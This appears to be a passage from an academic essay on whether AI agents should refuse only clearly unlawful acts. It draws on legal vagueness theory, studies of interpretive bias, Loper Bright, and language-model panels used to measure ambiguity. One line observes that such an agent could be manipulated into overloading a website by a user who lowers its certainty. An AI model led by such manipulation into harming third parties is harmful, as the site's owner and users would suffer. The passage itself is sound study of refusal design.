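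Re doubts that putting a number on clarity would mean much. An "80–20" reading could mean that the arguments for it outweigh the others by that much, but nobody knows how many points to give an argument. It could mean that the judge has an 80 per cent chance of keeping the same opinion after learning everything relevant, although judges who know all the same facts still disagree about which ones matter. Or it could mean that 80 per cent of qualified readers would agree. Re thinks percentages give a false sense of precision, and judges almost never use them in their opinions. Computer analysis has not produced an objective figure either. In *Measuring Clarity in Legal Text*, Choi (2024) found that computed estimates of how similar words are vary substantially with the collection of texts they are based on.

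Practising lawyers cannot easily avoid probabilities, because clients want to know their chances. In *A Court Would Likely (60-75%) Find*, Fore (2019) describes prediction as a constant part of legal advice. The title shows one way to make a prediction more precise, by putting a percentage range next to the word "likely". Fore mentions tax lawyers, who have to predict whether a client's position will satisfy the Internal Revenue Service.

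American tax lawyers already grade their opinions by how likely the client's position is to be correct. In a "will" opinion, the lawyer is almost certain, and lawyers often put the figure at 90 or 95 per cent. A "should" opinion means roughly 70 or 75 per cent, "more likely than not" means more than 50 per cent, "substantial authority" about 40 per cent, and "reasonable basis" perhaps 20 or 25 per cent. The 50 per cent figure comes from Treasury regulations, but the others are rough conventions that vary between lawyers.

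The grades have different uses, much as Re and Doerfler would recommend. A taxpayer who turns out to be wrong can generally avoid a penalty for understating tax if the position had substantial authority. If the taxpayer disclosed the position on the return, a reasonable basis is usually enough. The regulations also require advisers to ignore the chance that nobody will audit the return. O'Keefe and colleagues would put similar limits on an agent's court predictions.

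Tax practice shows that a profession can work with several thresholds and attach approximate numbers to them, but two lawyers might still grade the same transaction differently. A lawyer whose client is paying for a "should" opinion also has some reason to find that the tax position has a 70 per cent chance of being upheld.

An agent's predictions about courts would be easier to check than a judge's feeling that a text is clear. If the agent's estimates are accurate, courts that rule on a thousand acts to which it gave an 80 per cent chance of being unlawful should find about eight hundred of them unlawful. But courts rule on only some acts, and the ones that people litigate are not typical. Predicted agreement among readers is easier to test, because researchers can ask the readers.

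### What readers do when researchers ask them

In *Ambiguity About Ambiguity* (2010), Ward Farnsworth, Dustin Guzior and Anup Malani had nearly a thousand law students read statutes and say whether they were ambiguous. Some students gave their own opinion, while others said whether ordinary readers of English would disagree about the meaning. Blackman's blog post *New Article* (2009) reproduces the abstract of an early version of the paper.

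When students gave their own opinion, those with strong policy preferences about who should win were much less likely to find the statute ambiguous. The link largely disappeared when they had to think about ordinary readers instead. This gives some experimental support to Re's warning about certainty, since people who cared about the outcome tended to think the text clearly favored their side.

Farnsworth, Guzior and Malani (2011), in *Implicit Bias in Legal Interpretation*, then tested judgments about what a statute means, using more than 1,500 law students, most of them in their first semester. The students read short versions of real Supreme Court cases. In one, a man had offered to trade a gun for cocaine, and the students had to decide whether he had "used" a firearm in relation to a drug crime. Each student first said who should win as a matter of policy, then set that preference aside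 and chose a reading of the statute. Some were asked which reading better fitted the text's ordinary meaning, some which reading ordinary readers would prefer, and some what the drafters had intended.

The clearest results came from a case about a man who sold pornographic videos that included footage of a minor. The statute punished anyone who "knowingly" shipped such material, and the parties disputed whether he had to know the performer was under 18. The table shows how many students chose the government's reading, under which he did not have to know.

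| Question | Students who strongly wanted the defendant to win | Students who strongly wanted the government to win |
|---|---|---|
| Which reading better fits the ordinary meaning? | 11 per cent | 85 per cent |
| Which reading would ordinary readers think fits better? | 40 per cent | 37 per cent |

Both groups had clear instructions to ignore their preferences but plainly failed to do so on the ordinary-meaning question. Asking about ordinary readers removed almost all of the difference between the groups. Asking about the drafters' intentions did not reduce it much, perhaps because students imagined legislators who shared their views.

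The effect was weaker in other cases. Students rated their preferences and readings on four-point scales running from the defendant's side to the government's. Across all four cases, students whose preferences were one step closer to the government's side gave readings of their own that were about 0.53 of a step closer to it, on average, and guesses about ordinary readers that were about 0.21 of a step closer. Asking about ordinary readers therefore reduces the bias by more than half on average, but doesn't eliminate it.

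After two of the cases, students also predicted what a court would do, and Farnsworth and colleagues report that these predictions followed the students' preferences too. Each step in preference went with a shift of 0.18 of a step in the predictions for the gun case and 0.16 in a case about lawyers' fees, compared with 0.38 and 0.43 in the students' own readings. This bias may be a concern for an agent that relies on court prediction, but predicting a court seems to have made students considerably less biased than reading the statute for themselves.

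The students had only the disputed text and a few facts, without the precedents and arguments that a judge would have. More training might reduce the bias, although an earlier round of the research found no significant difference between students at the start and end of their first year. Farnsworth and colleagues suspect that judges share this bias. They compare how often each Supreme Court justice since 1953 voted for the government in divided criminal cases about the Constitution with how often the same justice did so in those about statutes and other rules. The correlation between the two rates is 0.94. A theory of interpretation probably would not make a justice equally friendly to prosecutors under such different texts. A justice's policy views would, though other factors may also contribute.

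An unbiased guess about ordinary readers may still be wrong. Farnsworth and colleagues could not check the guesses against real readers' views, because those readers have preferences of their own. The researchers therefore treat the ordinary reader as an imaginary figure, like the reasonable person in negligence law, who helps people focus on the conventional meaning of words.

*False Consensus Bias in Contract Interpretation* (Solan, Rosenblatt and Osherson, 2008) gives another reason to distrust such guesses. In the study, lay people and judges considered insurance disputes of a kind that had divided the courts. They had to decide whether an injury from sandblasting equipment was caused by "pollution", and whether a percussive force that damaged a building was "earth movement". They also estimated how many other people would agree with them.

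Participants disagreed about what the words covered, and both the lay people and the judges overestimated how many others shared their reading. Psychologists call this false consensus bias. Suppose, hypothetically, that 60 per cent of people think the sandblasting injury was pollution and 40 per cent think it was not, and that both groups expect 70 per cent of people to agree with them. The larger group is too confident, the smaller group wrongly thinks it is the majority, and both would probably call the policy clear.

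The bias appeared whichever party a reading helped, unlike the bias that Farnsworth and colleagues found. Asking people about other readers may stop them from favouring the side they want to win, but they may still assume that other readers think as they do. A judge or an agent could therefore be free of political bias and still be badly wrong about whether a text is clear.

People are also more likely to disagree about some cases than others. Solan and colleagues explain that everyone agrees a table is furniture, but some people are unsure about a lamp. They deliberately studied borderline cases, so their results provide little evidence of how well people agree on ordinary insurance claims.

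They recommend that judges check whether other judges have actually disagreed about a text, and treat such disagreement as evidence that it is ambiguous. This is better than relying on intuition, but it needs some limits. If any disagreement were enough, the parties to a contract could make it ambiguous just by arguing about it. Garner, who writes about legal language for the *ABA Journal*, wants readers to identify the kind of uncertainty they face, such as a doubtful word or doubtful grammar, before they call a text clear or unclear.

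A much larger, preregistered experiment had somewhat more hopeful results. Martínez (2025), in *Traditional and Computational Canons*, tested 2,373 lawyers and 4,533 non-lawyers on 180 disputes. About three-quarters of readers agreed on one reading, far more than would by chance, and lawyers predicted the majority's reading at a similar rate.

How encouraging this is depends on the threshold for clarity. If readers split 75 to 25 over a text, two picked at random will agree only 62.5 per cent of the time. The text would count as clear under a more-likely-than-not test but not under Kavanaugh's 80–20 test. It would also fail a test that requires "every reasonable official" to read it the same way.

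### *Loper Bright* and the case against clarity tests

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), partly because judges could not agree on whether statutes were clear. Under *Chevron*, an agency's interpretation of a statute it administered mattered only if the statute was ambiguous, in which case courts had to accept any reasonable interpretation by the agency.

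Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that ambiguity had always lacked a useful definition. Justice Scalia had asked in 1989, "How clear is clear?", and Roberts thought the Court was no closer to an answer. He called ambiguity an "impressionistic and malleable" concept, unsuited to deciding whether courts or agencies should interpret the law. The Court had to keep adjusting the doctrine that relied on ambiguity, and lower courts still applied that doctrine inconsistently.

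*Loper Bright* was about whether fishing companies had to pay for the federal observers on their boats, and judges disagreed about whether the statute was clear. Two judges on one appeals court found it ambiguous, and the third did not. Another appeals court seemed to avoid the question. Gorsuch compared the exercise to playing bingo blindfolded.

But the Court's main objection to *Chevron* was that it conflicted with a statute. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 tells courts to "decide all relevant questions of law", and the Court held that they cannot do this while deferring to an agency. The dissenters replied, as Capps (2025) describes in *Does the Law Ever Run Out?*, that if a statute is ambiguous because Congress's instructions have run out, choosing a reading is more a matter of policy than of law, so a court can leave it to the agency. The majority denied that ambiguity means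 the instructions have run out. The difficulty of identifying ambiguity was one reason the Court would not keep *Chevron* merely because it was an established precedent.

Perry argues that the Court should abandon the clearly established test for the same reason. Courts invented both doctrines, and neither appears in the relevant statute. Both give officials more freedom when the law is unclear. Judges also disagree about whether a precedent is clear, as they did about whether a statute was clear.

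One of Perry's examples is *Latits v. Phillips* (2017). Latits sped away from a traffic stop, and after a chase an officer shot and killed him. The Sixth Circuit held that the shooting was unconstitutional but granted the officer immunity. In two earlier cases, it had ruled against officers who shot drivers after the car was no longer a threat. The majority distinguished those cases because the drivers had only just begun to flee, while Latits was already in flight. Judge Eric Clay thought this difference did not matter.

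In *Corbitt v. Vickers* (2019), officers chasing a suspect came across an adult and several children in a yard and ordered them to the ground. After they obeyed, an officer fired at the family's dog, missed and hit a child. The Eleventh Circuit found no precedent that clearly applied to these unusual facts. A dissenting judge relied on the court's general rule against using excessive force when there is no apparent threat.

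Perry chose these cases because the judges in them disagreed, so they show that disagreement happens but not how often. Judges also disagree about whether officials violated the Constitution at all, and nobody suggests that courts should stop deciding that. Perry would need to show that judges disagree much more about whether the law was clear than about what the law is. The example of the two judges with different thresholds suggests why they might, but the cases do not show whether they do.

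Perry acknowledges several differences between the two doctrines. An agency normally has experts and plenty of time to interpret a statute, while a police officer may have only seconds to decide whether to shoot. This lack of time is a better reason for protecting the officer than *Chevron* offered for deferring to an agency, but it does not help a judge decide whether an earlier case was clear. It also does not apply to the many officials who had time to plan.

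Another difference is that *Chevron* concerned statutes, whereas immunity cases usually depend on comparing precedents. If anything, this helps Perry, because a judge comparing precedents has to choose a level of generality as well as a threshold for clarity, which leaves more to disagree about.

Perry also notes that immunity cases often depend on facts and practical judgment, which courts have traditionally been more willing to leave to officials. But a court can respect an officer's judgment without asking whether the law was clear, because it already has to allow for the speed and danger of the situation when it decides whether force was reasonable under the Fourth Amendment.

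The most serious difficulty is what would replace the test. After *Loper Bright*, judges can adopt the best reading of a statute, as courts have always had to do in cases without an agency. If the Court abolished the test and put nothing in its place, officials would be liable for every violation, including ones that no lawyer could have predicted. Perry suggests asking instead whether officials historically had immunity for similar conduct. Judges would then have to compare a modern Taser or car chase with something an officer might have done in 1871, and there is little reason to expect them to agree about that more often.

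The Court has not taken up Perry's argument. It applied the clearly established test in *Zorn* in March 2026, less than two years after *Loper Bright*.

The more-likely-than-not rule for AI agents resembles the way courts now find the best reading of a statute that an agency administers and act on it. Developers would no longer have to decide how clear a violation must be before an agent refuses, but two agents could still disagree about an act if one put the chance that it was illegal at 45 per cent and the other at 55.

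## Whether limiting duties to clear cases removes indeterminacy

The clear-violation standard could always determine whether an agent has a duty, even if lawyers disagree about which acts are clearly unlawful, because a disputed question can still have an answer. *No Right Answer?* (Dworkin, 1978) gives the example of Richard III, who either did or did not murder the princes in the Tower, though people still argue about it. A legal question is indeterminate when the law contains no answer to it, so further research cannot settle it. The clear-violation standard seems to avoid this problem by giving the agent no duty in such cases.

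### The argument for escape

The argument runs as follows:

1. Some acts are neither determinately lawful nor determinately unlawful.
2. Under the clear-violation standard, an agent has a duty to refuse an act only if the act is clearly unlawful.
3. An act that is neither determinately lawful nor determinately unlawful is not clearly unlawful, so the agent has no duty to refuse it.
4. Therefore it is always determinate whether the agent has a duty to refuse.

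The argument that limiting duties to clear cases removes indeterminacy assumes that every act is either definitely a clear violation or definitely not one. If it is sometimes indeterminate whether an act is *clearly* unlawful, then it is also indeterminate whether the agent must refuse it.

The idea behind the argument comes from Ronald Dworkin, a legal philosopher who held that even hard legal questions nearly always have a right answer. In his main example, a legislature declares "sacrilegious contracts" invalid. Tom and Tim sign a contract on a Sunday, and the community is divided over whether that makes it sacrilegious. Many lawyers would say that because the word is vague, there is no right answer about whether Tom can enforce the contract.

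Dworkin replied that the words of a statute do not settle its effect on their own, because courts also have rules for interpreting statutes. One possible rule is that if it is not true that a contract is sacrilegious, the law must treat it as false. Tom's contract would then be valid, and the vague word would leave no gap. Dworkin did not recommend this rule. He only wanted to show that vague language does not guarantee indeterminate law. Endicott (1997), in *The Use of Vague Language in Law and Adjudication*, a thesis that became the book *Vagueness in Law*, discusses the same argument as it appears in Dworkin's essay *Is There Really No Right Answer in Hard Cases?*

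The clear-violation standard applies this idea to an agent's duties. But Dworkin's rule would make Tom's contract valid, whereas the standard leaves open whether the act is legal.

The philosopher David Lyons thought that courts could close such gaps without any special rule, because a plaintiff whose case is unclear loses. Endicott objects with the example of a contract that requires goods to be "of satisfactory quality" when the goods are a borderline case. A buyer who paid in advance will sue for a refund, but if the buyer has not paid, the seller will sue for the price. On Lyons's view the plaintiff loses either way, so the winner depends on whether the buyer happened to pay early. Endicott accepts that a legal system can make plaintiffs or prosecutors lose unless their case is clear, but it has to add a rule to do so. The clear-violation standard is such a rule, so his objection to Lyons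 does not apply to it.

To work perfectly, the standard would need exact boundaries like those in another of Dworkin's examples. He imagines a law under which a contract is valid if both parties are over twenty-one and invalid if either is under sixteen. If the younger party is between sixteen and twenty, the contract is "inchoate", and the judge may enforce it or not. The agent may likewise proceed or refuse in the unclear zone, but only the word "clearly" marks the edge of that zone.

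### An agent that keeps sending more requests

In an invented example, the law forbids anyone to interfere substantially with another person's server, and an agent is collecting prices from a small shop's website. The shop notices nothing at one request per second, but 20,000 requests per second take the site down for everyone, which any lawyer would call unlawful.

The agent raises the rate in steps of one request per second. The shop could not notice any single increase, so it seems that if one rate is lawful, the next must be too. Repeating this inference 19,999 times leads to the conclusion that the agent may lawfully knock the site offline. Philosophers call this a sorites paradox, from the Greek word for a heap, because the same reasoning seems to show that a heap of sand is still a heap after someone has removed every grain.

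Under the clear-violation standard, the agent has to stop where the load becomes *clearly* unlawful, so it does not need to know where the load first becomes unlawful. But one more request per second never seems to make the load clearly unlawful either. Suppose that lawyers are most divided at about 5,000 requests per second, and that nobody doubts the illegality of 10,000. The agent may certainly go past 5,000, but it is much less obvious whether it may send 8,000 or 9,000. This is higher-order vagueness, or vagueness about where the clear cases of a vague word end and its borderline cases begin.

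The legal philosopher Joseph Raz made this objection to Dworkin in *Legal Reasons, Sources, and Gaps*. Navarro (2024) explains in *Legal Reasons, Normative Determinacy, and Rules of Closure* that Raz thought the law has ordinary gaps because legal rules use imprecise concepts. According to Endicott, Raz complained that Dworkin replaced one sharp line with two: one between cases where a word indisputably applies and disputable cases, and another between disputable cases and those where the word plainly does not apply. Usually neither line exists, because clear cases shade into unclear ones.

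Endicott's example is a British statute of 1994 that lets police shut down night-time gatherings where the music is likely to cause "serious distress" to people living nearby. He imagines a million organisers on trial together. The first seriously distressed people across most of Shropshire, each of the others played slightly more quietly than the one before, and the last was listening to "Greensleeves" on a Walkman. A court that has to convict or acquit each of them will at some point convict one and acquit the next, although nobody could have heard the difference. Convicting only in clear cases would not avoid this, because the court would still have to decide which clear case was the last.

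Wright (2010), in *The Illusion of Higher-Order Vagueness*, agrees that a special category for borderline cases would not make a vague word precise, but questions whether this proves that there are borderline cases of borderline cases without end. Even if there is no such endless series, the objection holds, because doubt about which cases are clear is enough to defeat the argument that limiting duties to clear cases removes indeterminacy.

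### Dworkin's answer

Dworkin anticipated the objection. He imagined all contracts arranged from clearly sacrilegious to clearly not, and raised the possibility that, about a third of the way along, it is unclear whether "this contract is sacrilegious" is true or is neither true nor false. His answer relies on his opponents' usual description of a gap, which is that a borderline statement is neither true nor false. If they are right, there is always a definite answer to whether the statement is true, as the table shows for the server.

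| "This load is unlawful" | "It is true that this load is unlawful" | The agent |
|---|---|---|
| True | True | Must refuse |
| False | False | May proceed |
| Neither true nor false | False | May proceed |

The agent has a definite duty whether the statement that an act breaks the law is true, false or neither. Dworkin conceded that someone using his rule could still be unsure which of the three applies to a case. But he thought this was a problem for his opponents, since they were the ones who claimed that every statement is true, false or neither.

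Endicott replies that people who believe in indeterminacy should stop describing borderline statements as neither true nor false. A cry of "Help!" is plainly neither, but a borderline statement may well be true, and the doubt is about whether it is. We can also say that there is no exact moment when dusk ends and darkness begins without inventing a third state between them. Likewise, it is unclear whether a load of 5,000 requests is unlawful, but that does not put it in a third legal condition.

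If that is right, the agent has to refuse only when a competent and informed lawyer would say without hesitation that the load is unlawful. This test is also vague, because lawyers will start to hesitate at different loads, and any one lawyer working down from 20,000 requests will be unsure where her own doubts begin. Dworkin's answer works against opponents who define a gap as a third truth value, but it does not help an agent decide whether to refuse a load of 9,000 requests.

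A more practical form of his answer is that if an agent has to ask whether an act is clearly unlawful, the act is not clearly unlawful. In *If it's clear, then it's clear that it's clear, or is it?*, Bobzien calls this kind of clarity "self-revealing", meaning that whatever is clear is also clearly clear. Many people hear a contradiction in saying that Tallulah is clearly tall but that it is unclear whether she is clearly tall. If clarity is instead "concealable", a case can be clear even though nobody can tell that it is. Many philosophers think that self-revealing clarity would get rid of higher-order vagueness, but Bobzien argues that the two are compatible.

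A developer could build an agent this way, and it would never get stuck, because it would treat any hesitation as permission to proceed. But the point where an agent hesitates does not mark a boundary in the law. Endicott points out that the same person could easily have begun to doubt at a different point in the series. Two copies of the agent could stop at 8,200 and 9,100 requests, and neither would have reason to think the other was wrong. The rule also makes agents easy to manipulate, since a user who wants the site offline only has to make the agent a little less sure.

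Endicott considers a mathematical version that is more favorable to Dworkin. Suppose the unclear zone seems to end at 7,500 requests, but there is some doubt about that edge up to 8,750, some doubt about the edge of that doubt up to 9,375, and so on, each time covering half the remaining distance to 10,000. Any increasing sequence of real numbers that never passes a fixed value has a limit, and the limit of these edges is 10,000. Every load below 10,000 is doubtful at some level, while loads of 10,000 or more are free of doubt at every level. A rule of refusing only acts that are free of doubt at every level would therefore have an exact boundary at 10,000.

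Endicott accepts that a revised form of Dworkin's rule would succeed if vague words worked like this. He doubts that they do, because people who use the word "tall" have no idea of an infinite series of finer and finer doubts about it. Even if the series existed, nobody could calculate its limit, so an agent could not use the rule.

Dworkin offers a different defence in his larger theory. He thought that judges should read a vague statute in whatever way best fits and justifies the law as a whole, so the right answer does not depend on the statute's words alone. Principles can narrow the choices. For example, the shop's interest in staying online might rule out any reading that permits 8,000 requests. But principles such as protecting liberty and preventing harm are vague too, and it is hard to see how they could justify treating 6,412 requests differently from 6,413. Dworkin also suggested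 that the need for a decision counts against calling the law indeterminate. Endicott answers that this need gives a court a reason to decide but no reason to prefer either side. Similarly, an agent must either send the next request or not, but having to choose gives it no reason to prefer either option.

### If there is an exact limit that nobody can know

The philosopher Timothy Williamson rejects the argument's first premise. His *Précis of "Vagueness"* holds that a vague statement about a borderline case is either true or false, but we cannot know which. On this view, interference becomes substantial at an exact number of requests. Most people find this incredible, but it lets Williamson keep ordinary logic, in which every statement is true or false. He argues that rival theories have trouble, particularly with higher-order vagueness.

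On this view, an act is clearly unlawful if people can know that it is unlawful. Knowledge requires a margin for error, because someone who would have been wrong about a very similar case is right only by luck. Suppose the hidden limit is 5,000 requests per second and people need a margin of 500. They can then know that a load is unlawful only if it is at least 5,500. By the same reasoning, they can know that they know this only if the load is at least 6,000.

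A load of 5,700 requests is therefore clearly unlawful, but it is not clear that it is clearly unlawful. People can know that it is unlawful without being in a position to know that they know. Each further "clearly" requires another 500 requests, so "clearly" can be applied exactly ten times to a load of 10,000. Endicott quotes Williamson's "mildly sceptical" conclusion that, except for truths of logic, there is always a limit to how many times we can add "we know that".

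If Williamson is right about vague words, vagueness makes neither the law nor the agent's duty indeterminate. An agent that had to refuse every unlawful act would have an equally determinate duty, with an exact limit of 5,000 requests instead of 5,500. The clear-violation standard would still be useful because it would not require the agent to refuse acts that nobody could know were unlawful. But at 5,700 requests, the agent would have a duty to refuse without being able to know for certain that it had one.

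The argument that limiting duties to clear cases removes indeterminacy fails whichever theory of vagueness is correct. If vague words leave some questions without an answer, so does "clearly unlawful", which is also vague. If they do not, vagueness never made the law indeterminate. The standard may help more when law is indeterminate for other reasons, such as a conflict between two statutes. An act that one statute requires and another forbids is probably not *clearly* unlawful, so the agent would have no duty to refuse it. But whether the statutes conflict may depend on how they are interpreted, and then it can be unclear how serious the conflict is.

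### Moving the line can create more doubtful cases

Limiting duties to clear violations may not reduce indeterminacy. Endicott suggests that "clearly sacrilegious" need not be any less vague than "sacrilegious". A defender of the standard could accept that some indeterminacy remains but still expect less of it, because the only doubtful cases would be those on the border between clear and unclear violations. But the number of doubtful cases depends on how many acts lie near the border, wherever it is.

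Limiting duties to clear cases can increase or decrease the number of doubtful acts, as an invented example shows. The example has two sets of 1,000 acts, sorted by the share of lawyers who would call each act unlawful. An agent must refuse an act if its share is above a threshold, and an act is doubtful if its share is within 0.1 of that threshold. The table gives the results for both sets.

| Set of 1,000 acts | Doubtful acts with a threshold of 0.5 (shares from 0.4 to 0.6) | Doubtful acts with a threshold of 0.9 (shares from 0.8 to 1.0) |
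|---|---|---|
| Everyday work | 20 | 180 |
| Litigated disputes | 400 | 50 |

In everyday work, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 makes nine times as many acts doubtful. Few everyday acts divide lawyers evenly, but many are probably unlawful even though some lawyers would defend them, such as copying a long article for colleagues or ignoring a website's terms of service. Among litigated disputes, the same change reduces the number of doubtful acts by seven-eighths. People seldom pay to litigate a case that nine lawyers in ten think they will lose, so litigated disputes tend to divide lawyers more evenly.

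A margin of 0.1 could bias the comparison, because it counts an act as doubtful under the higher threshold even if every lawyer would condemn it. A poll of 100 lawyers gives a more realistic margin. Its result would usually be within 0.1 of the true share if lawyers were evenly divided, but within about 0.06 if nine in ten agreed. If the acts between 0.8 and 1.0 are evenly spread, the smaller margin reduces the 180 doubtful acts to 108 and the 50 to 30. The higher threshold still leaves more acts in doubt than the lower one in everyday work, and fewer in litigated disputes.

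The number of doubtful acts is roughly the width of the doubtful band multiplied by the density of acts near the threshold. Raising the threshold reduces that number only if fewer acts lie near the new threshold than near the old one. A general office assistant may well encounter at least as many acts near the new threshold, but an agent that helps lawyers prepare for trial would probably face far fewer doubtful acts.

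Doubtful cases could also become common, even if they were rare at first, because people can adjust their requests to the rule. Endicott notes that clients often ask lawyers how far they can go, for example how little chocolate a product can contain and still be called "chocolate". A business that knows its agents will refuse only clear violations has a reason to ask for acts that fall just short of one.

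### Where else indeterminacy can reappear

Even if everyone agreed on what "clear" means, the agent would still have to decide how to describe its act. The same requests may be described as "reading a public website", which is lawful, or as "overloading a shop's server after the owner asked you to stop", which is not. The immunity cases involve the same dispute over level of generality.

The agent also needs to know which sources count. The owner's request to stop might appear in a file that tells automated visitors which pages to avoid, in the site's terms of service, or in an email. A trial court may have ruled on similar conduct, and the server may be in another country with a stricter statute. The same act can be clearly unlawful if all of these count but doubtful if only some do.

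Consulting more sources does not always make the law clearer. Endicott mentions an old statute against giving alms to a "valiant beggar", meaning one fit to work. If a court reads the statute in light of its purpose and makes an exception for foul weather, the law becomes vaguer than the statute's words, because someone has to decide how bad the weather must be. A canon requiring courts to apply penal statutes only to clear cases is vague for the same reason the clear-violation standard is.

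Finally, whether a violation is clear depends on who judges it. Suppose that 95 per cent of technology lawyers would call 8,000 requests per second unlawful, but only 70 per cent of all lawyers would. With a threshold of 90 per cent, the agent must refuse if it relies on the specialists but may proceed if it relies on the whole profession. The random panels of judges that O'Keefe and colleagues propose would rule only once a dispute reached them, so the agent would have to predict their ruling. Experiments suggest that people overestimate how many others share their reading of a text, so whoever makes the prediction is likely to think the law is clear more often than it is.

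The clear-violation standard leaves open how to describe the act, which sources to consult and who judges whether the act is unlawful. A rule of refusing whenever an act is more likely than not to be unlawful would leave the same questions open. The clear-violation standard adds the vagueness of "clear", which a developer can reduce by setting a numerical threshold.

### Whether it is worth moving the line

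The best defence of the standard is that mistakes about whether a violation is clear may do less harm than mistakes about whether conduct is illegal, even if there are just as many doubtful cases. *How Clear is “Clear”?* evaluates doctrines such as lenity in the same way, by comparing the harm that mistakes do.

The earlier break-even calculation makes this precise. With *p* as the probability that an act is unlawful, *H* as the harm from a violation and *R* as the loss from a needless refusal, the expected cost of going ahead exceeds that of refusing by

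*p* × *H* − (1 − *p*) × *R* = (*R* + *H*) × (*p* − *R* / (*R* + *H*)).

The difference is zero when *p* equals the break-even probability, *R* / (*R* + *H*), and grows steadily on either side of it. Near that point, the agent's decision in a doubtful case hardly matters. Moving the line closer to the break-even point is therefore a good idea.

Suppose that for website scraping a needless refusal does 9 units of harm and a violation does 1, so the break-even probability of a violation is 0.9. If the line for refusing is set at a probability of 0.5, then in a case exactly at the line, refusing does 4.5 units of harm on average and going ahead does 0.5, so the wrong choice adds 4 units. If the line is set at 0.9, both choices do 0.9 units of harm on average in a case at the line, so neither is worse.

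This can make up for a larger number of doubtful acts. Suppose these figures apply to every act in the everyday example, the shares of lawyers are accurate probabilities, and acts are evenly spread within each band. If the agent made the worse choice every time, the avoidable loss would total about 80 for the 20 doubtful acts around 0.5 and about 90 for the 180 around 0.9, so nine times as many doubtful acts would do only slightly more damage. The higher threshold also stops the agent from needlessly refusing the acts in between.

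The same calculation counts against the standard when the possible harm is grave. If a violation does 99 units of harm and a needless refusal does 1, the break-even probability of a violation is 0.01. When the threshold for refusal is 0.5, going ahead with an act right at the threshold does 49 more units of expected harm than refusing it. When the threshold is 0.9, the difference is 89. Raising the threshold therefore makes each doubtful case worse, in addition to the harm done by acts in the unclear zone.

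### A list of forbidden acts

A legislature could avoid the word "clear" by enacting a list of acts that agents must refuse. For example, the list might include sending a server more than 100 requests per second without the owner's permission. An agent could tell whether it was over that limit by counting requests, and no one would need to survey lawyers.

Precise words do not remove every doubt. Endicott opens with an Ontario regulation that forbids people in the Ottawa area to take or possess a bullfrog unless its tibia, a leg bone, is at least five centimetres long. The drafters presumably wanted to avoid a vague phrase such as "large bullfrog". But a frog might have one tibia above the limit and one below it, or a curved tibia that measures four centimetres with a ruler and six with a tape. The request limit would raise similar questions. A company might run fifty agents that each send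 99 requests, or one agent might send 3,000 requests in one second and then nothing for a minute. Still, most frogs have straight tibias of about the same length, and most uses of a website would fall plainly on one side of the limit.

The greater problem with a list is that its limits will often be wrong for the case at hand. A rate of 100 requests per second would not affect a large retailer's website, but 20 might shut down a village library's. The list would also omit whatever its drafters failed to foresee, which is a serious weakness when agents can do almost anything a person can do at a computer.

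An agent could also slow down gradually as the shop's server comes under strain, instead of choosing between full speed and refusal. This would prevent many problems, but it does not make the law precise. Endicott argues similarly that if organisers of noisy concerts could be guilty by degrees, a court would have to decide exactly how distressing each concert was. Loudness and duration both matter, and there may be no right answer about whether a very loud hour is worse than a fairly loud night. An agent would have similar difficulty comparing a short burst of requests with a moderate load that lasts all day.

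A list is most useful for acts that are common and easy to measure, with the clear-violation standard covering the rest. But someone with authority has to choose the numbers. In Endicott's view, a court that announces an exact limit for a vague rule is adopting a way to settle cases, not reporting what the rule already meant. A legislature can openly set such a limit, and can pick 100 requests per second merely because some number is necessary. A number picked by a developer will bind the developer's own agents, but the shop's owner or a court cannot use it to determine whether 99 requests were lawful.

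## Whether language models can tell clear law from unclear law

An agent that follows the clear-violation standard must tell clear violations from doubtful ones, usually without a lawyer to ask. It cannot survey lawyers before every act, but a developer can survey language models cheaply. Several research groups have done something like this, treating a rule as more ambiguous the more readers disagree about how it applies. They measure clarity as predictability, much as Farnsworth and colleagues did when they asked law students about ordinary readers.

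### Two measures of disagreement

He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, use entropy, a measure from information theory. A panel of language models judges whether a chatbot's reply complies with a rule. If a share *p* of the panel says that it does, the entropy is

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*).

This is 0 when the whole panel agrees and 1 when it splits evenly.

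*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler score, 4*x*(1 − *x*), where *x* is raters' average verdict on whether a policy permits an act, with yes counting as 1 and no as 0. If nine out of ten raters say yes, *x* is 0.9 and the score is 4 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.36. An even split gives 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1. The score is twice the chance that two verdicts drawn at random will conflict, which is 2*x*(1 − *x*). That chance is never more than one half, so doubling it gives a scale from 0 to 1. The paper averages the scores over many cases to rate the policy as a whole.

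| Split among ten readers | Entropy | 4*x*(1 − *x*) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 to 1 | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| 7 to 3 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| 5 to 5 | 1 | 1 |

For a single case, both measures rank the possible splits in the same order, so the choice between them matters little. But neither shows which side the majority is on. The score is 0.36 whether nine in ten readers think an act is lawful or nine in ten think it is unlawful, so an agent deciding whether to refuse also needs *x*.

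Dong and colleagues also allow for rules that do not address a case. Suppose a school forbids students to use AI for their homework, and a student uses it to quiz herself on the course. A rater may think the rule neither permits nor prohibits this. Dong and colleagues therefore ask about permission and prohibition separately, and count "no" to both as a verdict of one half. If every rater answers this way, the case scores 1, the same as an even split. This scoring suits the clear-violation standard, because an act belongs in the unclear zone whether lawyers disagree about it or agree that the law does not settle it.

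### How much models disagree about the same rule

He and colleagues turned Anthropic's 2023 constitution for Claude into 56 rules. Five open models then judged whether replies in real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. On 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For a rule that replies must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", at least one model disagreed in more than 85 per cent of them.

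They then used 5,000 conversations from WildChat, a large public collection, to test two ways of reducing disagreement. One was to tell the models how to interpret a rule. They wrote twelve instructions based on legal theories and canons of interpretation, such as reading a rule narrowly, or reading it broadly in light of its purpose. On the five rules that divided the panel most, entropy was at or near its highest without any such instruction. How much an instruction helped depended on the rule.

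If a developer gave every agent the same interpretive instruction, the agents would agree with one another, but not necessarily with the courts. The agents would be consistently wrong, for example, if they all read statutes more narrowly than the courts do.

The other method was to rewrite the rules. One model proposed new wordings, and a second model applied each one under all twelve instructions. He and colleagues looked for wordings that produced little disagreement without changing the meaning much. For the five rules they rewrote, average entropy fell from 0.27–0.41 to 0.02–0.10.

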